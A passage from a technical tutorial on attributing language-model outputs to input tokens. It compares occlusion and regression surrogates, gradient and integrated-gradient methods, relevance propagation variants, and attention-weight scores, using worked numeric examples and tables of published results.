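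Σₖ π(vₖ) (yₖ − b − Σᵢ wᵢ vₖᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The function π sets how much each run counts, and λ penalises large coefficients. This penalty, LASSO, makes many coefficients exactly zero.

LIME gives more weight to runs that stay close to the original prompt. The user has to choose how quickly the weight falls off, and no theory fixes that choice. KernelSHAP uses

π(v) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, m) × m × (d − m) ]

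where m is the number of parts that remain and C(d, m) is the number of subsets of that size. With this weighting, all subsets included and no penalty, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The weights are very uneven. With 20 parts, a run that keeps a single part has a weight of 0.05, while a run that keeps ten has a weight of about 0.000001. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty prompt, so the fit has to match both exactly.

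ContextCite weights all runs equally and keeps each sentence with probability one half. Its target is the logit of the answer's probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), which is unbounded and therefore suits a linear model better than p. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression could not estimate 98 coefficients from 32 runs, but LASSO can if only a few sentences matter. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

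Cohen-Wang and colleagues support the assumption that few sentences matter by counting those whose removal at least halves or doubles the probability of a statement. The count was usually small, but it removes one sentence at a time (leave-one-out), so it would miss sentences that repeat each other. The assumption is also weaker for single words. ContextCite predicted the effects of removal less accurately for words than for sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that more words matter and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same regression for individual tokens, with the same penalty, λ = 0.01. In both methods, a score of zero means that the estimated effect was too small to outweigh the penalty.

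Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sentences carry the same information. Suppose, for example, that n sentences state the same fact, and the target score drops by 1 only when all of them are removed. A linear model fitted without a penalty, with all runs weighted equally, gives each sentence a coefficient of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 0.5 for two copies and about 0.002 for ten, whereas the Shapley values would be 0.5 and 0.1. With ten copies, an average of one random run in 1,024 removes them all, so 32 runs will almost certainly miss the effect.

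The following table compares the number of runs for a prompt of 40 sentences, close to the average in HotpotQA.

| Method | Model runs | Interactions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 41 | None |
| Leave-one-out plus all pairs | 821 | Pairs |
| Exact Shapley values | About 1.1 trillion | All, averaged into one score per sentence |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 3,900 | The same, with sampling noise |
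| LIME or KernelSHAP | Set by the user, often about 1,000 | Averaged, with weights that depend on the method |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Averaged over prompts with about half the sentences missing |

The figure of 1,000 for LIME is the per-prompt cap set in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026). The prompts reached this cap even though they averaged only 15 sentences.

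### Measuring the noise

Leave-one-out results based on log-probabilities can vary between runs, even though the method involves no random sampling. Shilpika and colleagues note that graphics processors can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same prompt because the order of additions affects rounding. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how large a difference must be to exceed this variation.

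A Shapley value estimated from random orders has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the part's effect across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders. If a sentence's effect has a standard deviation of 1.5, then 100 orders give a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to distinguish a score of 0.4 from one of 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

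With a regression, the researcher can refit on a new set of random removals and measure how much the scores change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest holding out some of the runs. For each held-out run, the researcher adds up the scores of the sentences left in the input, then checks whether these sums rank the runs in the same order as the measured probabilities. A rank correlation near 1 means that the scores predict the relative effects of removals not used in the fit.

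A low correlation can occur because the fit had too few runs or because the model combines sentences in a way that no sum of separate scores can describe. Doubling the number of runs helps to distinguish these causes, since it should raise the correlation only in the first case.

### Whether occlusion is the ground truth

Researchers often treat occlusion as the correct answer that other methods approximate. Liu and colleagues do this explicitly, judging each faster method by how well it recovers the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores. "More faithful" in their results therefore means closer to leave-one-out with deletion. This standard is reasonable for a paper on computing those scores with less compute, but it doesn't establish that leave-one-out found everything the model relied on.

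The argument for treating occlusion as ground truth is that it measures an effect directly rather than inferring it. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-probability of the saved answer by 3, another method's estimate can't disprove that measurement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out an oracle for finding the single sentence whose deletion lowers the log-probability most.

Leave-one-out measures the exact effect of removing each sentence alone, but these effects need not add up to the effect of removing several together. This is why ContextCite, with 32 runs, matched or beat leave-one-out in tests that deleted several top-scoring sentences at once. Rezaee and colleagues compared sentence-level leave-one-out with a version of LIME that used the same kind of target score, on prompts that asked for a biography from a list of facts. The top sentence from leave-one-out was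 among LIME's two highest score levels in only 63% of cases. They also measured how much better the model could reproduce its original sentence from the selected facts than from the remaining ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was 0.149 with LIME's selection and 0.123 with leave-one-out's.

An occlusion result is exact only for the removal, prompt and target score that the researcher used. The researcher can safely report, for example, that deleting the fourth sentence made the answer 20 times less likely. To claim that the model relied on the fact in that sentence, the researcher should also replace the fact with a plausible false one and check that the target score falls again. If deleting the sentence had almost no effect, the next step is to find every statement of the same fact in the prompt and delete them all at once.

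## Gradients and relevance propagation

Scoring each token of a 1,000-token prompt with leave-one-out takes 1,001 forward passes. Gradient methods can score all the tokens with one forward and one backward pass. They use the slope of the target score to estimate the effect of a change without making it, and the estimate can be inaccurate. They also need extra memory for the backward pass.

### Gradient norm and input×gradient

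Write s for the target score and xᵢ for the embedding of token i. The backward pass produces a gradient ∇ᵢs for each token, with one number per entry of the embedding. Two formulas reduce the gradient to a single score:

- Gradient norm: ‖∇ᵢs‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries
- Input×gradient: xᵢ · ∇ᵢs, the dot product of the embedding and its gradient

For an embedding of (2, −1) with a gradient of (0.5, 3), the L1 norm of the gradient is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and input×gradient is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 3 = −2. Only input×gradient keeps the sign. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, also use the sum of the gradient's squared entries. They point out that researchers can score a word by adding up either the L1 norms or the sums of squares over its tokens.

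The gradient norm measures sensitivity to small changes, while input×gradient estimates the token's contribution to the score (the distinction illustrated by the two investments in the first section). This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant from the actual embedding to zero. Sensitivity helps find words whose rewording might flip an answer, and contribution helps find the words that support it.

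### Saturation and noise

The constant-slope assumption fails under saturation, where the score levels off and both formulas give values near zero, as in the first section's examples. Saturation also occurs inside attention heads. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a). If a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, this derivative is about 0.001, so the gradient barely reflects the features that caused the head to attend to that token.

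Gradients can also be noisy. A deep network's output can have many small bumps, and the slope at one point may reflect a bump instead of the overall trend. For example, the function x + 0.1 sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

Arras and colleagues show that input×gradient scores can be poor. They used about 28,600 sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, and attributed the logit difference between the verb's singular and plural forms to the input tokens. On GPT-2 small, input×gradient ranked the subject among the top two tokens 26% of the time, compared with 28% for random scores. On Llama 3.2 1B, it did so 37% of the time, compared with 24% for random scores. This is a plausibility test, but GPT-2 small chose the right verb form in 92% of the sentences, which would be hard to do without using the subject.

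SmoothGrad tries to reduce the noise by averaging gradients over n slightly altered copies of the input:

SGᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∇ᵢs(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is random noise, usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The researcher adds each εₖ to the embeddings to make a noisy copy, runs a forward and a backward pass on each copy, averages the gradients, and then takes the norm or multiplies by the embedding as before. For the bumpy function above, noise with σ = 0.03 brings the expected slope to between 0.89 and 1.11. However, an average over 50 copies still has a standard error of about 1, because the individual slopes vary widely.

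The choice of σ also determines whether SmoothGrad helps with saturation. In the three-token example from the first section, the attention weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values were 0, 2 and 2. The weighted sum was 0.8, but the output was capped at 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the noise added to each value almost never brings the sum below the cap, so the average gradient stays close to zero. With σ = 1, the sum falls below the cap about a third of the time, and multiplying the average gradient by the values gives scores of 0, 0.20 and 0.07. As Arras and colleagues note, researchers usually have no correct answer to tune such settings against.

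### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope along the whole way from a reference x′ to the actual input x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of one embedding entry as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

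1. Choose a reference embedding for every token.
2. For k = 1 to m, move all the embeddings a fraction k/m of the way from the reference to the input.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass at each point and save the gradients.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by x − x′, entry by entry.
5. Add up the entries of each token's embedding to get its score.

In the three-token example with a reference of zero, the weighted sum at α is 0.8α, so it reaches the cap at α = 0.625. The slope for B is 0.3 before that point and zero after it. B's average slope is therefore 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.1875, and multiplying by its value of 2 gives a score of 0.375. The same calculation gives C a score of 0.1 × 0.625 × 2 = 0.125. A scores zero because its value equals the reference.

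These scores sum to 0.5, the full output. This follows from a general property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = s(x) − s(x′)

Completeness gives researchers a way to check the number of steps. They add up all the scores and compare the total with the difference between the two target scores, which they can measure directly. In the example, the difference is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5:

| Steps | A | B | C | Sum | Error |
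|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.120 | 0.480 | 4% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.372 | 0.124 | 0.496 | 0.8% |

With one step and a zero reference, the method is the same as input×gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5%, and recommend adding steps if the error is larger. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

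A percentage error is misleading if the target score is nearly the same for the input and the reference, which can easily happen with a logit difference. Comparing the error with the largest token scores is better in that case. Errors on different tokens can also cancel in the sum, so researchers should double the number of steps and check that the ranking stays the same.

### How the reference and the path change the scores

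Passing the completeness check means only that the sum is accurate for the chosen reference. Suppose the reference in the three-token example gives every token a value of 1, to represent an average token. The weighted sum is then 1.0 at the reference and 0.8 at the input, so the output stays at the cap along the whole path. Every token scores zero, and completeness holds exactly, because the output is 0.5 at both ends. Without the cap, the same reference would give scores of −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with A's score the largest in magnitude because its value is below average.

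For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the reference because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, and zero length is the natural limit. They acknowledge that this embedding is not a valid input. They also advise checking that the target score is near zero at the reference, so that the attribution scores add up to almost the whole output. Common alternatives are the embeddings of padding tokens or of a neutral replacement text.

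The points on the straight path between a token's embedding and the reference usually don't correspond to any word. Most of the averaged gradients are therefore computed on inputs unlike the training data, which is also a problem with occlusion.

Normalisation can make values change very quickly near the start of this path. A typical normalisation step divides a vector by √(m + ε), where m is the mean of its squared entries and ε is a tiny constant. If m = 1 at the input and ε = 0.00001, the normalised vector reaches 95% of its full size by α = 0.01 and barely changes after that. Twenty evenly spaced steps begin at α = 0.05, so they miss nearly all of this change. A large completeness error is therefore a reason to add points near the reference.

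Other paths between the same two endpoints also satisfy completeness but divide the total differently. In the three-token example, a path can raise B's value from 0 to 2 before raising C's, or raise C's first. Averaging the scores from these two orders gives B and C their Shapley values from the previous section, 0.4 and 0.1, compared with 0.375 and 0.125 for the straight path.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. They also show that the choice of method is partly a matter of taste. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3 with a reference of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one throughout the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output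 stays at zero until both are present.

### Where input×gradient loses the total

Input×gradient has no completeness property in a transformer. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the problem to normalisation and attention.

Normalising the vector (3, 4) means dividing it by its length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the target score is the first normalised entry, 0.6. Raising the 3 also raises the length, so the target's slope with respect to the first entry is only 0.128. Its slope with respect to the second is −0.096. Input×gradient therefore gives 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384, which sum to zero. This sum correctly reflects that making the whole vector slightly longer doesn't change the normalised values, but it doesn't account for the 0.6. Treating the length of 5 as a constant gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the target.

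Ali and colleagues prove that input×gradient keeps only a fraction ε / (Var + ε) of the total score when it passes backward through a normalisation step, where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is about a hundred-thousandth. Most current language models normalise the vector just before computing the logits, so the whole score passes through this step. Individual token scores can still be large, whether positive or negative, but their sum is no longer related to the target.

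In attention, input×gradient counts the product of weight and value twice. If a head computes y = a × v, the method credits a × v to the weight and again to the value. The weight's credit then flows back to the tokens that determined the weight, and some heads end up with too much or too little influence on the final scores.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation, usually abbreviated to LRP for layer-wise relevance propagation, avoids these problems by dividing up a fixed total at every step. It starts with the target score and moves backward through the network. At each operation, it splits the amount that has arrived, called relevance, among the operation's inputs. For a layer that computes zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ, the standard rule is

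Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

so each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If two inputs add 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 10, they receive 15 and −5. The rule becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. With 3 and −2.9, the same neuron would pass back 300 and −290. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to limit this, which makes the total slightly inexact.

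Transformers need further rules for normalisation and for products. Ali and colleagues treat the normalising divisor and the attention weights as constants, a method later papers call CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Since the weights are constants, all the relevance of a head's output goes to the value vectors. In the three-token example, CP-LRP passes the output of 0.5 back to the sum of 0.8, then splits the 0.5 in proportion to the sum's terms, 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The scores are 0, 0.375 and 0.125, the same as for integrated gradients. The two methods agree here because the example is simple, but they generally differ in a network with many layers.

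CP-LRP assigns no relevance to a token for influencing where an attention head attends. Suppose that, in "The capital of France is", a head at the last position attends to "France" because earlier layers moved information about "capital" to the last position. CP-LRP assigns relevance to "France" for the information the head copied, but none to "capital" for causing the head to attend to "France".

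*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced rules that do give such credit. AttnLRP sends half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The weights' half then goes back through the softmax to the attention logits. Each logit is the product of a query vector (from the position that is reading) and a key vector (from the position being read), and AttnLRP splits the logit's relevance equally between them.

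The three-token example shows what the softmax step measures. Without the cap, the sum changes with each token's attention logit at a rate equal to its weight times the difference between its value and the weighted average of all the values, 0.8:

- A: 0.6 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.48
- B: 0.3 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.36
- C: 0.1 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.12

A's rate is negative because more attention to A means less to B and C. This fits the occlusion result in the previous section, where blocking attention to A raised the sum. But these rates are slopes, so a large change in attention can have quite a different effect.

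AttnLRP does not exactly conserve total relevance, because softmax gives nonzero weights even when all the attention logits are zero. Some of the relevance is assigned to these default weights and reaches no token. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier rules for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the text.

### Running both versions as a modified input×gradient

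Researchers can compute either version with ordinary automatic differentiation by rewriting a few operations so that the outputs stay the same but the gradients follow the relevance rules. They can do this in PyTorch with detach(), which makes a value constant in the backward pass. Ali and colleagues introduced this approach for attention and normalisation, and Arras and colleagues proved that it also works for the remaining rules, including those of AttnLRP.

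| Operation | Input×gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Differentiates the divisor | Detaches the divisor | Detaches the divisor |
| Nonlinear function g(z) | Slope at z | z × detached g(z)/z | z × detached g(z)/z |
| Attention weight × value | Full credit to both | Detaches the weight | Half credit to both |
| Softmax | Differentiates | Receives nothing | Differentiates |

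To give each factor half the credit, the code replaces a product ab with 0.5ab plus a detached copy of 0.5ab. The result is still ab, but the gradient for each factor is half as large. Many recent models also multiply two vectors inside the feed-forward block, and the researcher has to choose a rule for that product.

After these changes, the steps are the same as for input×gradient:

1. Run the rewritten model and confirm that its logits match the original's.
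2. Run the backward pass from the target score.
3. Take the dot product of each token's embedding and its gradient.

A second check for CP-LRP is to set all biases, the constants that many layers add to their outputs, to zero in a test copy of the model. Biases absorb some of the relevance, so without them the token scores should sum to the copy's target score. If they don't, the code probably contains a mistake.

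The CP-LRP column follows the implementation by Arras and colleagues, who call the method LRP. Ali and colleagues used ordinary gradients for the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block, so two papers may report different numbers under the same name. A write-up should therefore list the rule it uses for each operation. For architectures that nobody has rewritten yet, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules directly to the graph of operations that the differentiation software records.

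### When relevance propagation disagrees with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that AttnLRP's equal split can depend on how a programmer writes a formula. For example, if a model calculates 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by first computing 2 × 3, the split gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate result, which passes 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If the model first computes 3 × 4, the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and the 4 receive 6 each.

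| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out gives each of the three numbers a score of 24 either way, because setting any one of them to zero removes the whole output. Plain input×gradient also gives each number 24. Those scores sum to 72, so a method whose scores must sum to 24 has to divide the credit for a joint effect. With the equal split, that division depends on the order of operations.

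You et al. then built two small image classifiers that computed the same function but ordered their matrix multiplications differently. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. Neither method matched leave-one-out, with correlations of about ±0.07 for AttnLRP and −0.37 for integrated gradients. The classifiers had no softmax, whereas in a standard transformer the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this reordering. The experiment therefore shows a flaw in the rule but doesn't measure how much it matters in practice.

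Their second experiment used BERT models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using short passages from SST and longer reviews from IMDb. For leave-one-out, they blocked attention to one token at a time and measured the change in the logit. They also ran a removal test, which compares deleting the highest-scored tokens first with deleting the lowest-scored first. A larger gap is better.

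| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDb: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | **0.83** | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | **0.52** | 0.79 | **0.26** | **6.75** |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP does, but the difference on IMDb is negligible. In the removal test, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDb. You et al. describe CP-LRP as generally worse on removal tests, but their results support this only for SST.

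The SST correlation is surprising because blocking a token changes the attention weights, and CP-LRP ignores such changes. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation partly to its softmax rule, which uses a slope to estimate what can be a large change. They also tried using CP-LRP's treatment of attention in only some of BERT's 12 layers. The best choice was the last six layers on SST (correlation 0.55) but roughly the first seven to nine on IMDb (0.30), so the experiment doesn't give a general rule for mixing the two methods.

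Leave-one-out did worse than both relevance methods on the removal test, which deletes many tokens at once. Closeness to leave-one-out is therefore not enough to determine which method is more faithful overall.

The better version also depends on the model. In the subject–verb test by Arras and colleagues, these were the shares of sentences in which the subject was among the top two tokens:

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
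|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 69% | **78%** |
| GPT-2 small | **74%** | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | **82%** | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | **88%** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | **89%** |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order reverses for GPT-2. The two versions differ by only a few lines of code, so a practitioner can run both and use occlusion to check the tokens where their results disagree.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

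Jantsch and colleagues describe the backward pass in a different way. A model computes a token's logit as the dot product of its last internal vector and a fixed vector for that token, t. Layer-wise Target Propagation asks which vector would play the same role one layer earlier, so that its dot product with the internal vector there gives that vector's contribution to the logit. They call this the effective target. For each layer, the method updates it in two steps:

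t_mid = t + g_FFN(t)

t_new = t_mid + g_attn(t_mid)

The first term in each line covers the part of the internal vector that bypasses the block. The functions g_FFN and g_attn carry the target backward through the feed-forward and attention blocks, using values saved from the forward pass. Once the backward pass has gone through the first layer, the score of token i is xᵢ · t⁽⁰⁾ᵢ, the dot product of its embedding and the effective target at its position.

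Inside each block, the method separates content from control. In attention, the value path carries content, while the query and key paths control which positions the head reads from. In most recent models, the feed-forward blocks multiply a content signal by a gate, which controls how much of it passes. Weights that sum to 1 in each block determine how much each path counts. In attention, the default weights are 0.5 for values and 0.25 each for queries and keys. In feed-forward blocks, they are 0.5 each for the content and the gate.

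With these defaults, the formulas make the same splits as AttnLRP, which gives half of a head's relevance to the values and a quarter each to queries and keys. The main practical addition is that users can change the weights. In tests on factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues got the best results for input tokens with 50% to 70% of the weight on content. Their comparison with other input attribution methods, covered in a later section, did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP.

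The scores don't add up exactly to the logit, because the method uses the same softmax rule as AttnLRP. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the summed scores and the logit (0 for an exact match) was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for input×gradient. Researchers therefore shouldn't read a token's score as its percentage of the logit. Jantsch and colleagues also warn that the method ignores second-order effects, in which the influence of one component depends on another.

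The method is linear in t once the forward pass has fixed the saved values, so a researcher can explain a logit difference by starting from the target's vector minus the foil's.

### Adding second-order effects with HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add curvature, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Their score for token i combines three quantities:

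Aᵢ = Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ traces attention through the layers to the predicted position and weights it by the size of the value vectors. These shares sum to 1.
- Sᵢ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The full table of second derivatives would be far too large to compute, so the method estimates Sᵢ from its products with random vectors.
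- Iᵢ measures how much the probabilities for the next token change when the researcher masks token i.

Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5. Equal weights don't give the two terms equal influence, because curvature and changes in probability have different units. All three quantities are nonnegative, so HETA, like the gradient norm, can't show whether a token supports or opposes the answer.

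Curvature can reveal an effect where the slope is zero but the function bends, such as at the bottom of a valley. It doesn't solve saturation in general. Pramanik and colleagues use the function log(1 + eᶻ) to show how gradients miss large effects when z is far below zero. At z = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.000045, yet raising z to 0 would increase the output by 0.69. In the three-token example, both derivatives are exactly zero above the cap, so only the masking term, a form of occlusion, would give B a positive score.

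That term requires a forward pass per token, so HETA loses the main advantage of gradients. To reduce the computation needed for the curvature term, Pramanik and colleagues approximate it within windows of 512 tokens, and for Llama 3.1 70B they compute it in only the last six layers. They still report that HETA runs slower and uses more memory than other methods, and that it is less efficient on long texts.

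## Attention weights as attribution

Attention weights take the least extra computation to obtain of any attribution scores, because the model already computes them during an ordinary forward pass. Using them requires no backward pass, altered prompts or reference input. But the raw weights can be misleading in several ways, and researchers have proposed a different fix for each.

### What an attention weight measures

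The attention weight aᵢⱼ depends on the query vector at position i and the key vectors at the positions i can attend to, but not on the value vectors. It therefore shows how much the head attends to position j from position i, but not what the head copies from j or what later layers do with it.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. They also don't depend on the target score. After "The key to the cabinets", the weights at the last position are the same whether the researcher wants to explain "is" or "are", so they can't explain why one scored higher than the other. Above the first layer, the vector at position j also contains information that earlier layers copied from other tokens, so the weight on position j isn't a weight on token j alone.

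It is also easy to read the weights at the wrong position. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so the weights that helped produce the first token of an answer are those at the last position of the prompt.

### Choosing heads and layers

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 attention weights for each pair of positions, so "the attention score" is ambiguous. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses the last layer for its attention baseline, while *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) averages over all layers and heads. The two papers' results for "attention" therefore come from different methods.

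A single head can give a much clearer picture than an average over heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* shows a model using a match report to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated text. However, choosing a head because its heat map looks sensible selects for plausibility. It is safer to choose heads on one set of examples and test them on another.

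When the answer and the passage span several tokens, the weights must also be combined across tokens. A common rule averages them over the answer's tokens and sums them over the passage's tokens. The sum favours long passages, but averaging over the passage instead would dilute the weight on a single copied number.

### Attention sinks

In many models, most of the attention goes to a token with little meaning, usually the first one. Researchers call this an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token received 52% of all attention on a sample of web text. In Llama 3.1 405B, the figure was almost 80% for a typical prompt, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

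The attention sink lets a head have almost no effect. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually short value vectors, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. Its key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token still receives large weights. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest.

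"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks, such as the start token, keep tokens from mixing too much as information passes through many layers. In its experiments, changing one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", affected the other positions' vectors much more when the start token had been removed. A researcher should therefore leave the start token in the prompt and exclude it only from the attribution scores.

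The order of operations matters when excluding it. In this invented example, the first head is almost idle and the second is reading X and Y:

| | Sink | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Rescale each head to sum to 1 without the sink, then average | | **0.56** | 0.44 |
| Average the heads, then rescale | | 0.23 | **0.77** |

Rescaling each head first gives the idle head as much influence as the active one and reverses the ranking. Averaging first avoids this.

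Some attention sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that the sink in vision-language models encodes global information that shapes the output. A researcher can check the norms of a sink's value vectors before discarding it.

### Weighting by the size of the value vector

Kobayashi and colleagues correct for small value vectors by measuring the length of the whole vector that the head adds for each position:

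‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here W_V and b_V turn the vector at position j into a value vector, and W_O is the head's output matrix. In the three-token example from the first section, this gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.6 and 0.2, so A no longer comes first.

For BERT's separator tokens, the rank correlation between the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors was −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT's transformed vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, but its attention weights had no such pattern, so a map of the weights alone would not show how BERT discounts common words.

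A length has no sign, so this method can give high scores to contributions that cancel. Suppose a head adds (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1) for three positions. The lengths are 3, 3 and 1, but the first two vectors cancel, so the total is (0, 1).

Ferrando and colleagues describe a signed alternative, which takes the dot product of each contribution with the output vector uₜ for the target token:

aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) · uₜ

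If uₜ is (0.5, 2), the scores are 1.5, −1.5 and 2. If uₜ is replaced with the target's vector minus the foil's, the scores explain the difference between the two logits. The score covers only the head's direct effect on the logit, not what later layers do with the head's output. Like the length, it also assigns credit to positions in the layer below, which may already contain a mixture of tokens.

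### Tracing attention back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied this mixing in a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. In their examples, the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. By then, every position's vector may carry similar information, so it makes little difference which one a head attends to.

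Their first remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along every path from an upper position back to an input token. It also has to account for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector past the attention block. Let W⁽ˡ⁾ be the matrix of weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and I the identity matrix. Rollout uses

A⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5 W⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 I

R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ … A⁽²⁾ A⁽¹⁾

where L is the number of layers. Row i of R gives the scores of all input tokens for position i. The 0.5 assumes that a position keeps half of its own vector and takes the other half from attention, whatever the actual sizes of the two.

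For example, take three tokens and two layers in a language model, where each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. Position 3 then has weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 after the residual correction. Position 2 has 1/4 and 3/4, and position 1 has only itself. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, the matrix product is a sum over paths. Three paths lead from position 3 back to token 1:

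- Through position 1: 1/6 × 1 = 0.167
- Through position 2: 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.042
- Through position 3: 2/3 × 1/6 = 0.111

Token 1 therefore scores 0.32. The same calculation gives token 2 a score of 0.24 and token 3 a score of 0.44.

Tokens 1 and 2 get different scores even though position 3 attends to them equally, because later positions can read earlier ones but not the reverse. With 32 such layers, token 1 would receive more than 99.9% of the total. Abnar and Zuidema tested encoders, in which every position can read every other, and warn that models with one-way attention need a correction for this bias. A simple check is to compute rollout with uniform weights, as in this example, and compare the result with the real scores.

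Attention flow, their other remedy, treats the corrected weights as pipe capacities. A token's score is the maximum flow, the most that can travel between the upper position and that token without exceeding any pipe's capacity, so each path is limited by its narrowest pipe. In the example, the narrowest pipe on each of the three paths to token 1 is 1/6, so its score is 0.5. Tokens 2 and 3 score 0.33 and 0.67. The scores sum to more than 1 because the method computes each token's maximum separately.

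In deeper networks, paths share connections, so attention flow needs a maximum-flow algorithm. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. Doubling the prompt length multiplies the computation by 16, and Ferrando and colleagues note that this is why researchers seldom use attention flow.

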